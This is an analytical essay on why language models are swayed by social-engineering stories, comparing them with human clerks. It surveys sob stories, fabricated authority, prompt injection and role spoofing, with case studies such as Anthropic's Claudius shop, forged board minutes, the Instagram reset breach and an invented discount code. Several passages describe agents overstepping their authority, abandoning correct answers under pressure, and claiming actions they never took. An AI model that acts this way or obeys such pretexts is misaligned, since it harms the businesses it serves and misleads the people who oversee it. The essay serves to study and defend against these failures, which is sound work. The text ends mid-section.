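# Why language models fall for social-engineering stories, and whether newer models still do

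## What it means to deceive a language model with a story

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Companies use language models to answer customers, look up records, issue refunds and, increasingly, spend money on someone's behalf. People can sometimes get a model to do something its operator has forbidden by telling it something untrue, such as that they have lost their job or that they work for head office. Security specialists call this social engineering, the name they already used for the much older practice of tricking people.

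### From predicting text to handling money

Developers build an assistant in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they train a neural network on an enormous collection of books, articles, code and forum posts until it predicts well how each text continues. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that this can require modeling the characters in a text. To continue a story in which two colleagues want the same job, for example, the network has to model what each of them wants and is hiding from the other. After pre-training, the network can already play an assistant to some extent. If it is given a transcript in which a helpful assistant answers questions, it will write the assistant's next line.

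Post-training then shapes the text predictor into an assistant. Developers feed the model dialogues between a user and an assistant, and adjust it so that helpful and accurate replies become more likely and harmful ones less likely. Marks and colleagues argue that the model remains a text predictor, and that post-training mostly refines the character whose replies it writes. They find this view useful but are unsure how complete it is.

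A shop that wants to use such an assistant does not need to retrain it. It writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any customer speaks. Customers may never see them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by where they come from. OpenAI's own rules stand at the top, the instructions of the business that deploys the model come next, and the user's come below those. Text from web pages, attachments and tools has no authority unless someone higher up grants it. (OpenAI calls the business's instructions "developer" messages and keeps the word "system" for its own.)

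A message's rank therefore depends on the channel it arrives through. If a shopper types that she manages the shop, her message still carries only a shopper's authority under OpenAI's scheme, because she sent it through the shoppers' channel. The model has to learn this ranking in training, since nothing inside it enforces the ranking as a password check would. OpenAI concedes that its released models do not yet fully reflect the document. Lecture slides from UT Austin attribute the underlying difficulty to the way a model reads the user's request and an attacker's text in a single context, as the same kind of tokens (the word fragments it takes as input).

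A mistaken sentence does little harm until the model can act on it. An agent is a language model that can act through tools, for example to send money, issue refunds or change accounts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, warns that agents pose heightened risks because people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm. To use a tool, the model writes a short message, such as an order to pay a customer, through the same process it uses to write her an apology. The surrounding software then runs the tool and returns the result to the model.

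### One refund, told three ways

The broadest of the definitions in *social engineering*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, covers deceiving a person into revealing sensitive information, obtaining unauthorised access or committing fraud, by first gaining the person's confidence and trust. If the target need not be human, social engineering means getting a target to act against its instructions or interests through deception or pressure, without a technical break-in. The pretext is the false story that makes the improper request look proper. *What is pretexting?*, an IBM explainer by Holdsworth and Kosinski, traces the "con" in "con man" to the confidence such a story wins.

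Suppose a shop's system prompt allows refunds within thirty days of purchase. A customer wants a refund for a working $80 kettle she bought seven weeks ago.

She might tell a sob story, an invented tale of hardship. She writes that she has lost her job, that her rent is due on Friday, and that the $80 would get her through the week.

Or she might use fabricated authority, falsely claiming to be, or to speak for, someone entitled to give the instruction. She might say that she works in the shop's regional office, has already approved an exception for this order, and only needs the assistant to process it.

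She can appeal to feeling without inventing any facts about the order. She tells the assistant that it is the only one who has been kind to her all day, that she would hate to leave a bad review after such a nice chat, and that she needs an answer in the next five minutes. Appeals to feeling include flattery, guilt and urgency. They also include appeals to kinship, where a speaker claims the loyalty owed to family or to one's own people.

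The versions differ in what would follow if the customer were telling the truth. If she really were in hardship, the clerk might sympathise, but the purchase would still be outside the thirty days, and the clerk would have to refuse unless the shop allows discretion. If a claim of authority were true, it would justify the refund, so it makes sense to check it. Flattery has no bearing on whether she is owed a refund, so there is almost nothing to check.

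Actual fraudsters mix all of these. He, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SEA*, built a simulated world of payment, shopping and messaging apps in which one language model plays a con artist and another plays a user's personal agent. The attacker may impersonate a relative, invoke authority, invent a deadline or appeal to emotion, and it switches from urgency to emotional pressure when the agent refuses. It also starts with small requests and escalates, in one sequence from $50 for parking to a $3,000 deposit for surgery. *SEA* counts an attack as successful only if money moves or sensitive information leaks. More generally, the attack success rate is the share of test attacks that end in the forbidden payment, disclosure or action.

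*Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) studies one AI agent misleading another. Under its definition, a claim of authority is an attack only if the speaker uses it deliberately and in a way that misleads about something the task depends on. Some claims of authority are legitimate, since managers do sometimes approve exceptions. The same condition applies to human callers. A deceptive request still counts as an attempt if the agent refuses it, so the number of attempts can differ from the number of successes.

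### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

The kettle customer could also skip the story and attach a receipt containing a line of text that orders the shop's assistant to approve the refund. If the assistant obeys, this is prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an outsider as an instruction from its owner. The attack can succeed without anyone making the refund look deserved, because it relies on confusion about who is giving orders.

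People use the term "prompt injection" inconsistently. Willison (2024), the programmer who coined it, complained that people kept using it to mean jailbreaking. On his definitions, as quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, prompt injection targets an application that combines a developer's trusted text with a stranger's untrusted text, while jailbreaking tries to subvert the safety filters built into the model. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* limits the term to attacks involving a third party, someone other than the user, and classes them as a type of social engineering. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, applies "direct prompt injection" to customers who talk service agents into refunds they are not owed. On the definitions above, this would often be plain social engineering.

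The loose usage reflects a real overlap. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. The email was written as a colleague's follow-up about a restructuring, and it stated that the assistant had full authorisation to process employee profiles. In testing with one particular user request, the attack worked half the time. It was an injection because the instructions came from an outsider's email, and it also used fabricated authority.

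It is still useful to distinguish deceptive stories from injected commands, because models can differ in which one they resist, and a single score for "manipulation" would hide that difference. He and colleagues ran their scams once as pure conversation and once with injected commands added. On the Chinese-language tasks, adding the commands raised the attack success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 18.1% to 68.8%. Against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the rate fell from 35.0% to 15.6%, perhaps because a blunt order to ignore safety rules made the scam easier to recognize.

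A jailbreak is an attempt to get something the model's developer has trained it to withhold from everybody. A late refund, by contrast, is harmless in itself, and the same assistant would be right to grant it if the shop allowed refunds for sixty days. People also use stories to jailbreak models, and those attempts are social engineering too. Boots cites work by Meincke and colleagues in which persuasive framing, including appeals to authority, made models more likely to comply with objectionable requests.

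### What "falling for it" can mean

If the assistant responds to the sob story by saying it is sorry the customer lost her job, it has accepted a false claim, at least in the sense that its reply treats the claim as true. This may not be a failure. A polite clerk would not ask for proof either, and the assistant can sympathize and still decline the refund.

Suppose instead that the assistant correctly says the purchase was seven weeks ago, the customer insists it was three, and the assistant apologises and agrees, abandoning a correct answer. Researchers usually study this as sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy or its instructions. Counting changed answers is a crude way to measure it. *BASIL* (2025) points out that a user's objection may contain valid evidence, in which case changing the answer is rational. *Good Arguments Against the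 People Pleasers* (2026) reports that models switch more often when their first answer was wrong, but that a non-trivial share of switches still abandon a correct one.

A model needs to judge both the source of a message and its content. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) call this capacity epistemic vigilance in *Correction or Manipulation?*, borrowing the term from research on human communication. A vigilant listener accepts good corrections while resisting bad ones.

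The last possibility is that the assistant issues the refund, which is a forbidden action. Only this outcome costs the shop money.

A model that abandons correct answers under pressure may still refuse to take unauthorized actions. Basta and colleagues tested seven models on both. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, gave up correct answers in 96 to 100% of conversations in which a user pressed it towards a wrong one. As a customer-support agent under similar pressure, it never changed an account without valid verification in 960 conversations. However, the right decision was unusually clear in the support task because a system message stated whether verification had succeeded, which rarely happens in real cons.

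Boots found the opposite combination in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. While the model was preparing a factual brief, a second agent asked it to publish the brief without the user's approval. When the second agent also invoked an earlier, limited agreement to help, requests for unauthorised publication rose from 26 of 60 cases to 58 of 60. The facts in the brief stayed correct throughout. A model can therefore overstep its permission without getting any facts wrong, though results from one small model in two fictional tasks cannot show how common this is.

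In another kind of failure, called an ungrounded action claim, a model says it has done something that it has not, such as making a refund. These claims can make failures harder to count. In one of He and colleagues' examples, an agent says it has already called the police, though it used no tool at all. They counted 195 such claims from Claude Opus 4.6 across the 160 Chinese-language tasks. Anyone who scored those conversations from the text alone would credit the model with defensive actions it never took.

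### What a comparison with people would require

The best-known claim that models are worse than people at resisting social engineering comes from a Schneier on Security essay, *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*. It calls current models "far more gullible than people" and says that they fall for flattery, appeals to groupthink and false urgency that would not fool a third-grader. The essay supports the comparison with an argument and some anecdotes, but no experiment. It also acknowledges that people get fooled, citing a caller who posed as a police officer and persuaded fast-food managers to strip-search their employees. OpenAI, in its piece on designing agents, expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a human agent, but this is a forecast and is also not backed by measurement.

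The dispute is over the gullibility gap, which is the difference between how often a model and a person accept the same false story under the same conditions. Matching the story and the conditions is hard. The model and the person have to get the same story, because a script that someone has refined against chatbots for a month will make people look less gullible by comparison. They need the same stakes, because a clerk who gives away $80 may lose her job, while a volunteer handing out pretend money in a laboratory risks nothing. They also need the same information, and a clerk who can hear the caller's voice or ask a colleague has more to go on than a model reading text. Finally, the comparison needs recorded answers from people, because most people overestimate how well they would behave at the drive-through window.

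Boots's experiments, which include no human participants, kept the facts, the requested action and the actual permissions fixed and changed only the appeal. A comparison between models and people needs the same kind of control. Suppose a model refunds a kettle in 40 of 100 conversations when the customer tells a sob story, and human clerks do so in 20. If the model also refunds it in 35 of 100 conversations when the customer simply asks, and the clerks in 2, then the story raised the model's refund rate by 5 points and the clerks' by 18. The story influenced the clerks more, even though the model gave more refunds. The test should also include customers who are owed a refund, because otherwise a clerk who refuses everyone would get the best score.

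Researchers also disagree about why the stories work. One explanation is that models lack the context that protects people, such as a sense of what is normal in a job and a manager to ask. Another is that post-training rewards replies that please people. Researchers at the Wharton business school point to the human writing that models learn from. They call the resulting behaviour "parahuman", meaning that it resembles human social reactions although the system is not human. These explanations are compatible, but they lead to different expectations about whether people are harder to deceive than models, and whether newer models are harder to deceive than older ones. Progress is hard to measure because attackers have changed their methods. OpenAI reports that as models became less vulnerable to crude planted commands, attackers began adding social engineering to those commands.

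## Cases in which models were talked round

In 2023, chatbot users shared a trick of asking a model to play their late grandmother, who had supposedly recited forbidden information to them at bedtime. The model could give away only text. By 2025, companies were letting models set prices, send money and reset passwords, and people tried stories on those models too. In the newer cases, the model usually did a job that a person could also do, so one can ask how an ordinary employee would have handled the same request.

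### Anthropic's office shop

For about a month in the spring of 2025, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office. *Project Vend*, Anthropic's report on this first phase, appeared that June. The shop was a fridge with some baskets on top and a tablet for paying. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over Slack, while staff from Andon Labs, an AI safety company, restocked the shop. According to its system prompt, Claudius owned the business, should make a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

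The customers were Anthropic employees, and the company says they tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they got the chance. They talked it into issuing numerous discount codes, and many other customers then got it to lower prices it had already quoted them. It also gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube.

In CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that stress-tests the models, says a member of his team got $200 out of Claudius by telling it that it had already promised him a discount. A human shop assistant would remember whether she had made that promise, or would ask the customer to show it to her. It was harder for Claudius to check its earlier messages, because the shop's full history did not fit in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once.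 It relied on notes it had kept, and Anthropic lists memory among the main difficulties of the first phase.

Claudius's instructions made it the owner of the shop, so it had the authority to give the other discounts, most of which an ordinary shop assistant would have had to refuse. Its reason to refuse them was that they were ruining the business. One employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25% off when 99% of its customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius replied that this was an excellent point and announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

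Some of the losses had nothing to do with persuasion. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid because it quoted prices without doing any research. It also did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. Mistakes like these cost money even when customers are honest, so the shop's balance is a bad measure of how easily people deceived Claudius.

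Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes the second phase, in which the company moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later to Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic gave Claudius customer records and a list of what each item had cost. It also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, built on the same model, to act as chief executive and keep Claudius in line.

Before the new chief executive agent took up its post, staff were voting on its name, and an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague then told Claudius, without evidence, that their entire part of the organisation had voted for that name, and Claudius accepted the claim. The same colleague next proposed changing "Big Dawg" to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive of the business. The people running the project had to step in and give the job back to the agent, Seymour Cash.

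Claudius could have sent one Slack message asking the absent colleagues to cast their own votes, as anyone counting votes for an office poll would have done. That would have dealt with the false claim, but the claim was only about a name. Claudius itself turned a vote on what to call the chief executive into a vote on who the chief executive was. A human clerk would have known that an office poll about a name cannot appoint a chief executive.

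In another episode, a member of the education team said they had seen several people take things from the fridge without paying. Claudius asked what was missing so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, although nobody knew who they were. It then asked the person who had reported the thefts to become its security officer and offered $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone, Claudius backed down and said the chief executive would have to approve.

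The theft report and the onion contract are often cited alongside the fake vote as examples of a gullible machine, but they are better described as a model overstepping its job. The report of theft may have been true, and most shop assistants would have believed it too. They would then have told a manager, whereas the model tried to hire a security guard. In the onion case, a product engineer asked for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a US law of 1958 bans such contracts. Nobody had lied to the agents about the contract, and few shop assistants would have known of the law, but an assistant might still have refused because an office snack shop has no business trading in onions.

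Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the models to be helpful. The company says that the employees involved were having fun, and that their tricks also served as red-teaming, which is deliberately attacking a system to find its weak points.

### The newsroom trial

In mid-November 2025 Anthropic lent the shop to The Wall Street Journal. Joanna Stern, who looked after the machine, described what happened in *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025). The machine was a cabinet attached to a large fridge, with no locks or sensors, and Stern stocked it by hand. Claudius started with $1,000. The journalists knew that Anthropic wanted them to test it.

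The first version again ran on Sonnet 3.7. It kept to its rules while only a handful of people were in the Slack channel. It said it would not order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions, and it turned down cigarettes because selling them requires a licence and an age check. Stern then opened the channel to nearly 70 colleagues.

Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, took hours and more than 140 messages to convince Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962 in the basement of Moscow State University. Claudius eventually announced a two-hour event for the following Monday during which everything in the machine would be free.

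Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, succeeded more quickly. He told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius cut every price to zero. Stern calls the rule clearly fake, but even a real one would not have justified the demand. Someone who has revealed a name in a chat should delete the message and perhaps apologise; giving away snacks does not help the person named. An ordinary employee could have refused without knowing whether the rule existed, and a more cautious one would have kept charging while checking with the compliance department.

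Around the same time, Claudius accepted that the PlayStation was for "marketing purposes" and agreed to buy it after all. It also bought a live fish and some bottles of wine, gave everything away, and ended up more than $1,000 in the red. In this version of the setup, however, Stern had to approve each purchase. A purchasing manager trying to protect the money would have stopped the PlayStation at that stage.

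After a week, the newsroom received the second version, in which Sonnet 4.5 ran Claudius and Seymour Cash supervised. Claudius could now place orders of up to $80 without asking anyone. Seymour ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius turned down requests for lower prices and special stock.

Long then presented a PDF purporting to show that the business was a public-benefit corporation (a company with a legal purpose besides profit) and that its purpose included fun for the newspaper's employees. She also forged the minutes of a board meeting, naming people in the Slack channel as board members. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and halted all for-profit vending.

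At first the agents handled this well. Claudius wrote to Seymour that the minutes appeared to be fabricated and that someone was attempting fraud. Seymour told it to get one of four named colleagues to confirm on the record that the meeting had taken place, and to accept no orders based on the minutes until then. This would have been easy to check, because the supposed board members were in the channel. But the two agents went on discussing the matter between themselves, Seymour accepted the board's decision, and everything in the machine was free again. Stern's account mentions no confirmation from any of the four.

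This is the most informative of the shop stories because the agents gave in even though they had recognised the forgery and named the right way to check it. Failure to spot the forgery therefore cannot explain what went wrong. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius lost track of its goals because instructions and conversations had filled its context window. Graham added that earlier models would have done far worse, and that the model in the trial had fewer guardrails than the Claude that the public uses. That difference in guardrails limits what the trial can show about ordinary customer-service assistants.

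A person might not have held out either. An employee who received such minutes would normally phone her boss and refuse to act on them until the boss confirmed. But the fast-food managers who obeyed a caller posing as a police officer could also have phoned someone, and did not.

### Strangers with something to gain

The people in the shop stories were playing and risked nothing by lying, but in the spring of 2026 criminals used a false story against an AI-assisted support tool that Meta had built for people locked out of their Instagram accounts. *Hackers Gained Access to Instagram Accounts by Tricking Meta AI* (Cawley, 2026) describes how the attackers pretended to be locked-out owners and asked for the password reset to go to their own email address. According to Krebs on Security (2026), hackers briefly posted pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior US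 Space Force official. They also claimed to have taken a number of short, desirable account names with a resale value of more than half a million dollars.

Meta's filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected. Android Authority's later report, *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts*, cites New York Times figures of about 34,000 users affected and roughly 20,000 accounts compromised. Meta's count may be somewhat too high. In *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta describes its figure of 37 users in that state as an upper bound because some of the people who reset a password may have been the real owners.

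The obvious check was to compare the new email address with the one on file. Meta said in its letter that the support tool itself "worked properly", and that a bug in separate code had left this comparison out. If so, it is misleading to say that the attackers talked the model round, because the model passed on a request that the rest of the system should have rejected.

A support clerk who could see the address on file would have noticed that it did not match and asked for proof of identity, but one who saw only what the software showed her might well have sent the link. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Black Lotus Labs, part of the telecommunications company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that attackers also use social engineering to get unauthorised access from human support staff, and that AI bots are equally eager to help. The Instagram breach has the best official documentation of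 these cases and did the most harm, but it provides the least evidence about whether models are more gullible than people.

*The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa's article in a Syracuse University law journal, discusses a social media post by the owner of a small British business whose website had a chatbot to answer customers' questions. The chatbot had no authority to offer discounts, but one customer spent an hour persuading it to create a discount and then to keep raising it. The discount went from 25% to 80% on goods worth £8,000, dev.ua reports. The owner cancelled the order, and the customer threatened to sue.

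According to the owner's follow-up comments, the customer got the chatbot to show off its arithmetic, moved on to percentage discounts on an imaginary order, and acted impressed by the answers. The chatbot eventually made up a discount code. By this account, the customer used flattery and needed no pretext, since he made no checkable claim about himself. The chatbot could, however, have checked whether it had the authority to offer a discount. A human assistant might also have enjoyed doing the sums, but she would have known that she could not set prices, that 80% off would mean a heavy loss, and that no such code existed. She would have told the customer to ask the owner in the morning. The account rests on one anonymous post, so it deserves less weight than the newspaper's trial, where the messages survive.

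### A plea for a sick uncle

In February 2026 a stranger appeared to get several hundred thousand dollars from an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde by telling it a sob story. Nik Pash, an engineer at OpenAI, had given the agent an account on the social network X and a wallet holding $50,000 in SOL, a cryptocurrency. According to ForkLog, he told it to turn the money into $1 million. Strangers then created a token named after the agent and gave the agent about 5% of the supply.

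A user calling himself "treasure David" told the agent that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL for treatment. The agent sent him all the tokens it held. HodlFM (2026) valued them at about $441,788 and ForkLog at about $250,000.

The agent does not seem to have acted out of pity. Its reply to the plea began "If he died tomorrow I would laugh", and it asked for updates. SolanaFloor reports that the agent already had a habit of sending small amounts to people who asked for help, often with a sarcastic comment, and that the intended gift this time was the equivalent of $300 to $320. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) attributes the size of the gift to a software crash. The crash had erased the agent's record of what it already owned, so it wrongly treated its entire holdings as a recent purchase.

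The episode is therefore a poor example of a model giving way to an emotional appeal, although headlines presented it as one. The uncle's illness explains at most the $300, and perhaps not even that, since the agent might have sent the same amount to someone who asked without giving a reason. An employee told to multiply her employer's money would have refused to give any of it to a stranger, because the money was not meant for charity. If her employer tolerated small gifts, she might have sent the $300, but she would have checked the balance first. Some observers also suspected that the episode was a stunt to promote the token.

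### A false owner, and the attempts that failed

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a stranger poses as an agent's owner. They set up six agents, four running on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, an email account, access to the chat service Discord, and control of its own virtual computer. The researchers then invited twenty colleagues to spend two weeks interacting with the agents and trying to break them.

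In one case, a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent caught the impostor when he wrote in the channel where the conversation was already under way, but took him for its owner when he opened a new channel and wrote there. Anyone can choose a display name, so it proved nothing in either channel. Shapira and colleagues stress that a displayed identity does not establish authority.

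If an employee got an odd order in her manager's name from an unfamiliar account, the account alone would give her good reason to refuse until she had spoken to the manager. Employees do sometimes act on such messages, and the study did not test people in the agents' role, so it does not show how often a person would have made the same mistake.

Unlike the other cases, this study also describes attempts that failed. Shapira and colleagues present eleven case studies in which things went wrong and five in which the agents resisted. In one of the five, an agent rejected a social-engineering attempt, and in another, an agent refused to help forge the sender of an email. These counts don't give a success rate, because the researchers chose the eleven as representative examples of failure. They point out that a single concrete example is often enough to demonstrate a weakness.

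Every other story here was also told because the trick worked, though with less disclosure of that selection. If each of the 70 journalists had tried ten tricks on Claudius over the three weeks and three had succeeded spectacularly, the success rate would have been below half of one per cent. The newspaper would have had much the same article if three tricks out of six had worked, and nobody published the number of attempts.

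The reported cases are failures, but the same systems also resisted some attempts or ran for months without trouble. Claudius refused when Anthropic's employees ordered sensitive items or asked how to make harmful substances, and at first it refused the journalists' request for a PlayStation. The British owner said that his chatbot had worked without trouble for more than six months before the exchange about percentages. Anthropic also reports that its employees eventually grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals, so a fall in the number of successful tricks can mean that people lost interest in trying.

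The anecdotes could also understate the problem. Journalists and red-teamers publish their successes, but thieves have good reason to keep quiet, and a shop may never notice that it refunded a few dozen customers who weren't owed the money. According to Meta's filing in Maine, the Instagram breach occurred on 17 April and was discovered on 31 May. Krebs on Security reports that word of the trick began to spread on Telegram that same day.

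## First explanation: models lack the context that protects people

In a January 2026 IEEE Spectrum essay, also posted on Schneier on Security, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan call models more gullible than people. They argue that people judge a request by its whole context, while a model has little besides the words to judge by.

### What stops a person

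Schneier and Raghavan describe three layers of defence. The first is instinct. People can judge tone and motive from very little information, they have a sense of what is normal, and they take extra care when a loss would be large or irreversible. The second is social learning. People remember who helped them and who cheated them, and feelings such as gratitude and anger lead them to treat each accordingly. The third is institutional. Employers train staff in procedures and approvals and tell them whom to ask about unusual requests. This layer protects even a clerk who is a poor judge of character, because she can follow the rule without realising that a customer is lying.

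People also have what the essay calls an interruption reflex. When something feels wrong, they stop acting out of habit and think again. This works even when they don't recognise the trick. A drive-through worker who doesn't know what a customer is up to can still say she will ask her boss, whereas a model, according to the essay, "will just make the call". Schneier and Raghavan blame this partly on developers, who designed models to give an answer rather than admit ignorance.

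According to this explanation, a model can know the rules and still fall for a story. If someone describes a fast-food restaurant to a chatbot and asks whether the worker should give a customer all the money, it will say no. But when the chatbot is the worker, it can be fooled because it cannot tell whether it is really taking orders or working through a hypothetical scenario.

Human defences do fail, but successful con artists often have to work slowly and build a false context around the victim. In the "big store" cons of the Depression, teams of swindlers set up entire fake businesses. According to this explanation, such a deception usually takes much less effort against a model than against a person.

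### One sequence of tokens

When a customer writes to a shop's agent, the shop's software joins the system prompt, the conversation so far, any documents or tool results, and the new message into one sequence of tokens. It starts each message with a special marker, followed by a word for the sender's role, such as "user" or "tool".

Customers cannot forge the marker itself. If someone types the same characters into a message, the software converts them to ordinary text tokens, as Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*. A model could therefore always work out which channel a passage came through by looking back to the last genuine marker and reading the word after it. Edelman and colleagues point out that a network with only two layers could do this.

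The model then computes a likely next token, adds it to the sequence, and repeats until the reply is complete. Nothing in this procedure makes it wait for outside information. It can write "let me check with the office" or call a tool to look something up, but only if its training or instructions have made that likely.

Even a model that reads the markers perfectly can identify only the channel a message came through. A customer's claim to be the regional manager is just text, and nothing in the input confirms it unless the shop makes its managers log in and passes the result to the agent.

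### "I am the regional manager"

Suppose a woman walks up to the counter, says she is the regional manager and tells the clerk to refund the seven-week-old kettle. The clerk can see her face and hear her voice, and may have met the real regional manager or at least know his name. The clerk also knows how managers at this company usually behave, and may find it odd that one would come to the till about an $80 kettle. She can ask the colleague beside her, phone the regional office on a number she already has, or tell the woman to come back tomorrow.

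The shop's agent has the system prompt, the customer's message and perhaps the order record. From its training, it knows a lot about regional managers in general, including that people sometimes impersonate them, but probably nothing about this one. It can ask for proof, but a customer who has lied about her job can also lie about her staff number, and the agent cannot check the number without a staff list.

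Some of this difference comes from the chat format rather than the model. A person answering the same chat would not see a face or hear a voice either, but she would still remember an impostor from the week before and could ask a supervisor.

Operators can also supply some of the missing context. In the tests by Basta and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B was otherwise easily swayed, but it resisted when a system message told it whether verification had succeeded. This is good evidence for Schneier and Raghavan's view.

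### Memory and repeated attempts

A clerk who has refunded a kettle because of a false story will be warier of the next person who claims to be a regional manager, and will recognise the same woman if she comes back. Schneier and Raghavan say that models do not learn defences from repeated interactions in this way. Unless the operator stores information from earlier conversations and adds it to the model's input, the agent has no record that a customer lied to it in a separate conversation an hour ago.

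Unlike the model, the attacker remembers earlier attempts and can drop the versions that failed. Repetition helps her even if she never improves the story. If a story works in 2% of conversations and the attempts are independent, 50 tries give her a 64% chance of at least one success. A shop that tested its agent with one attempt per story would consider the agent fairly safe.

Some evidence suggests that persistence helps attackers. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) cites earlier work in which human testers and attacks that adapt to the model's responses came close to 100% success against models with near-perfect scores on standard tests. That work tested injected commands, not sob stories, and the attackers changed their methods as they went, so it does not show how much forgetting alone contributes.

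Operators also have some choice over whether a model forgets. A fraudster who phones a large call centre gets a different clerk each time, so the centre keeps notes on the account and circulates warnings. A shop can do the same for its agent, or block a customer after several suspicious requests. Forgetting sometimes helps the model, because it erases any false context a liar has built up. Schneier and Raghavan mention that Simon Willison clears a conversation that has gone wrong and starts again, because it is hard to get a model back on track. A fresh start would have undone the hours of work Katherine Long put into Claudius.

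### What models register about the speaker

According to the essay, models see "tokens", not "hierarchies and intentions". Researchers can test part of this claim by examining how a model internally represents who is speaking.

Ye and colleagues tested whether models rely on role markers to tell who is speaking. They used probes, simple classifiers that predict some property of a text from a network's activations, the numbers it computes for each token. They trained the probes on ordinary web text, wrapping the same passages in the markers for different roles so that the probes could learn only how the markers changed the activations. Then they relabelled real users' messages from 200 conversations as tool output and ran them through four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. If the models relied on the markers, the probes should have classed the messages as tool output.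 Instead, they gave a probability of 76 to 88% that a user was speaking, depending on the model, and never more than 20% that the text came from a tool.

This affected what the models did. In 1,000 trials, Ye and colleagues had an agent summarise web pages that contained a hidden command to leak a file. The command was always the same, but the text around it varied, and sometimes stated that the user had written the command. The agent obeyed in 2% of the trials where the probe's score for the command was least like that of a user's words, and in 70% of the trials where the score was most like it. A plain statement about who was speaking could have much the same effect inside the model as the genuine marker.

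Ye and colleagues conclude that models identify speakers by how they sound. Edelman and colleagues, who tested newer models, found something less uniform. They asked models directly whether a given snippet had come from a tool, after planting either misleading content or imitation formatting in the conversation. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever fooled by the content but failed on the formatting, while GPT-5.4 was fooled more often by the content. With both cues combined, the models readily mistook an outsider's text for the user's. In one set of simulated office tasks, Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6% of the malicious requests when the real user made them and 29.7% when they arrived in tool output disguised as a user's message. (The test let attackers insert any text they liked, which some real tools would filter.)

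Edelman and colleagues attribute this to the training data. In ordinary conversations, users sound like users and tool output looks like data, so a model that uses these cues is almost always right and doesn't need to learn the reliable rule.

These experiments concern the channel a message arrives through, but a customer who lies about her job is using the right channel and misstating her rank. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, compared real and claimed differences in rank by giving Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, pairs of contradictory instructions about things like length and language. In some prompts, one instruction came from the system prompt and the other from the user. In others, both were in the user's message, which attributed one to a large majority of people and the other to a minority. Zeng then estimated how much each instruction contributed to the first token of the reply.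 The system prompt's instruction contributed at least as much as the user's in only 6.5% of cases, while the majority's contributed at least as much as the minority's in 71%. In this test, a difference in rank that the user merely asserted influenced the model more often than a real one did.

A larger experiment, reported in *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), supports this. It tested 14 open-weight models, keeping the wording of each instruction fixed while changing how it reached the model. When a task involved choosing a tool or writing a file, a policy placed first in the real system message took priority less often than the same policy sent in a user message and labelled as the operator's. Every model showed this gap, which ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points.

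Models also respond to how authoritative a source sounds on factual questions. In Kumar and Chopra's *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), a note falsely saying that a "verified source" endorsed a wrong answer overturned between 45 and 88% of correct trivia answers in seven of eight models. More tentative notes with the same wrong answer overturned fewer. The eighth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed no increase in wrong answers.

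Kumar and Chopra then looked in the models' activations for what produces the effect. They found one pattern associated with endorsement by a source and another with endorsement by a user who claimed to be an expert. In Qwen3.5, removing the source pattern cut agreement with an incorrect source by 70 percentage points and with an incorrect user by 17. Removing the user pattern cut agreement with the source by 11 points and with the user by 42. Two other models behaved similarly, so these models do, to some degree, represent who vouches for a claim. The experiment used trivia, so a model that accepts a wrong date from a "verified source" may still refuse to pay a stranger.

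The essay's remark about tokens and hierarchies is therefore too strong. Models do recognize speakers and their authority, but they infer much of this from the wording, which the liar controls. A confident voice can also sway a human clerk, but she has other evidence to weigh against it.

### When the agent could have checked

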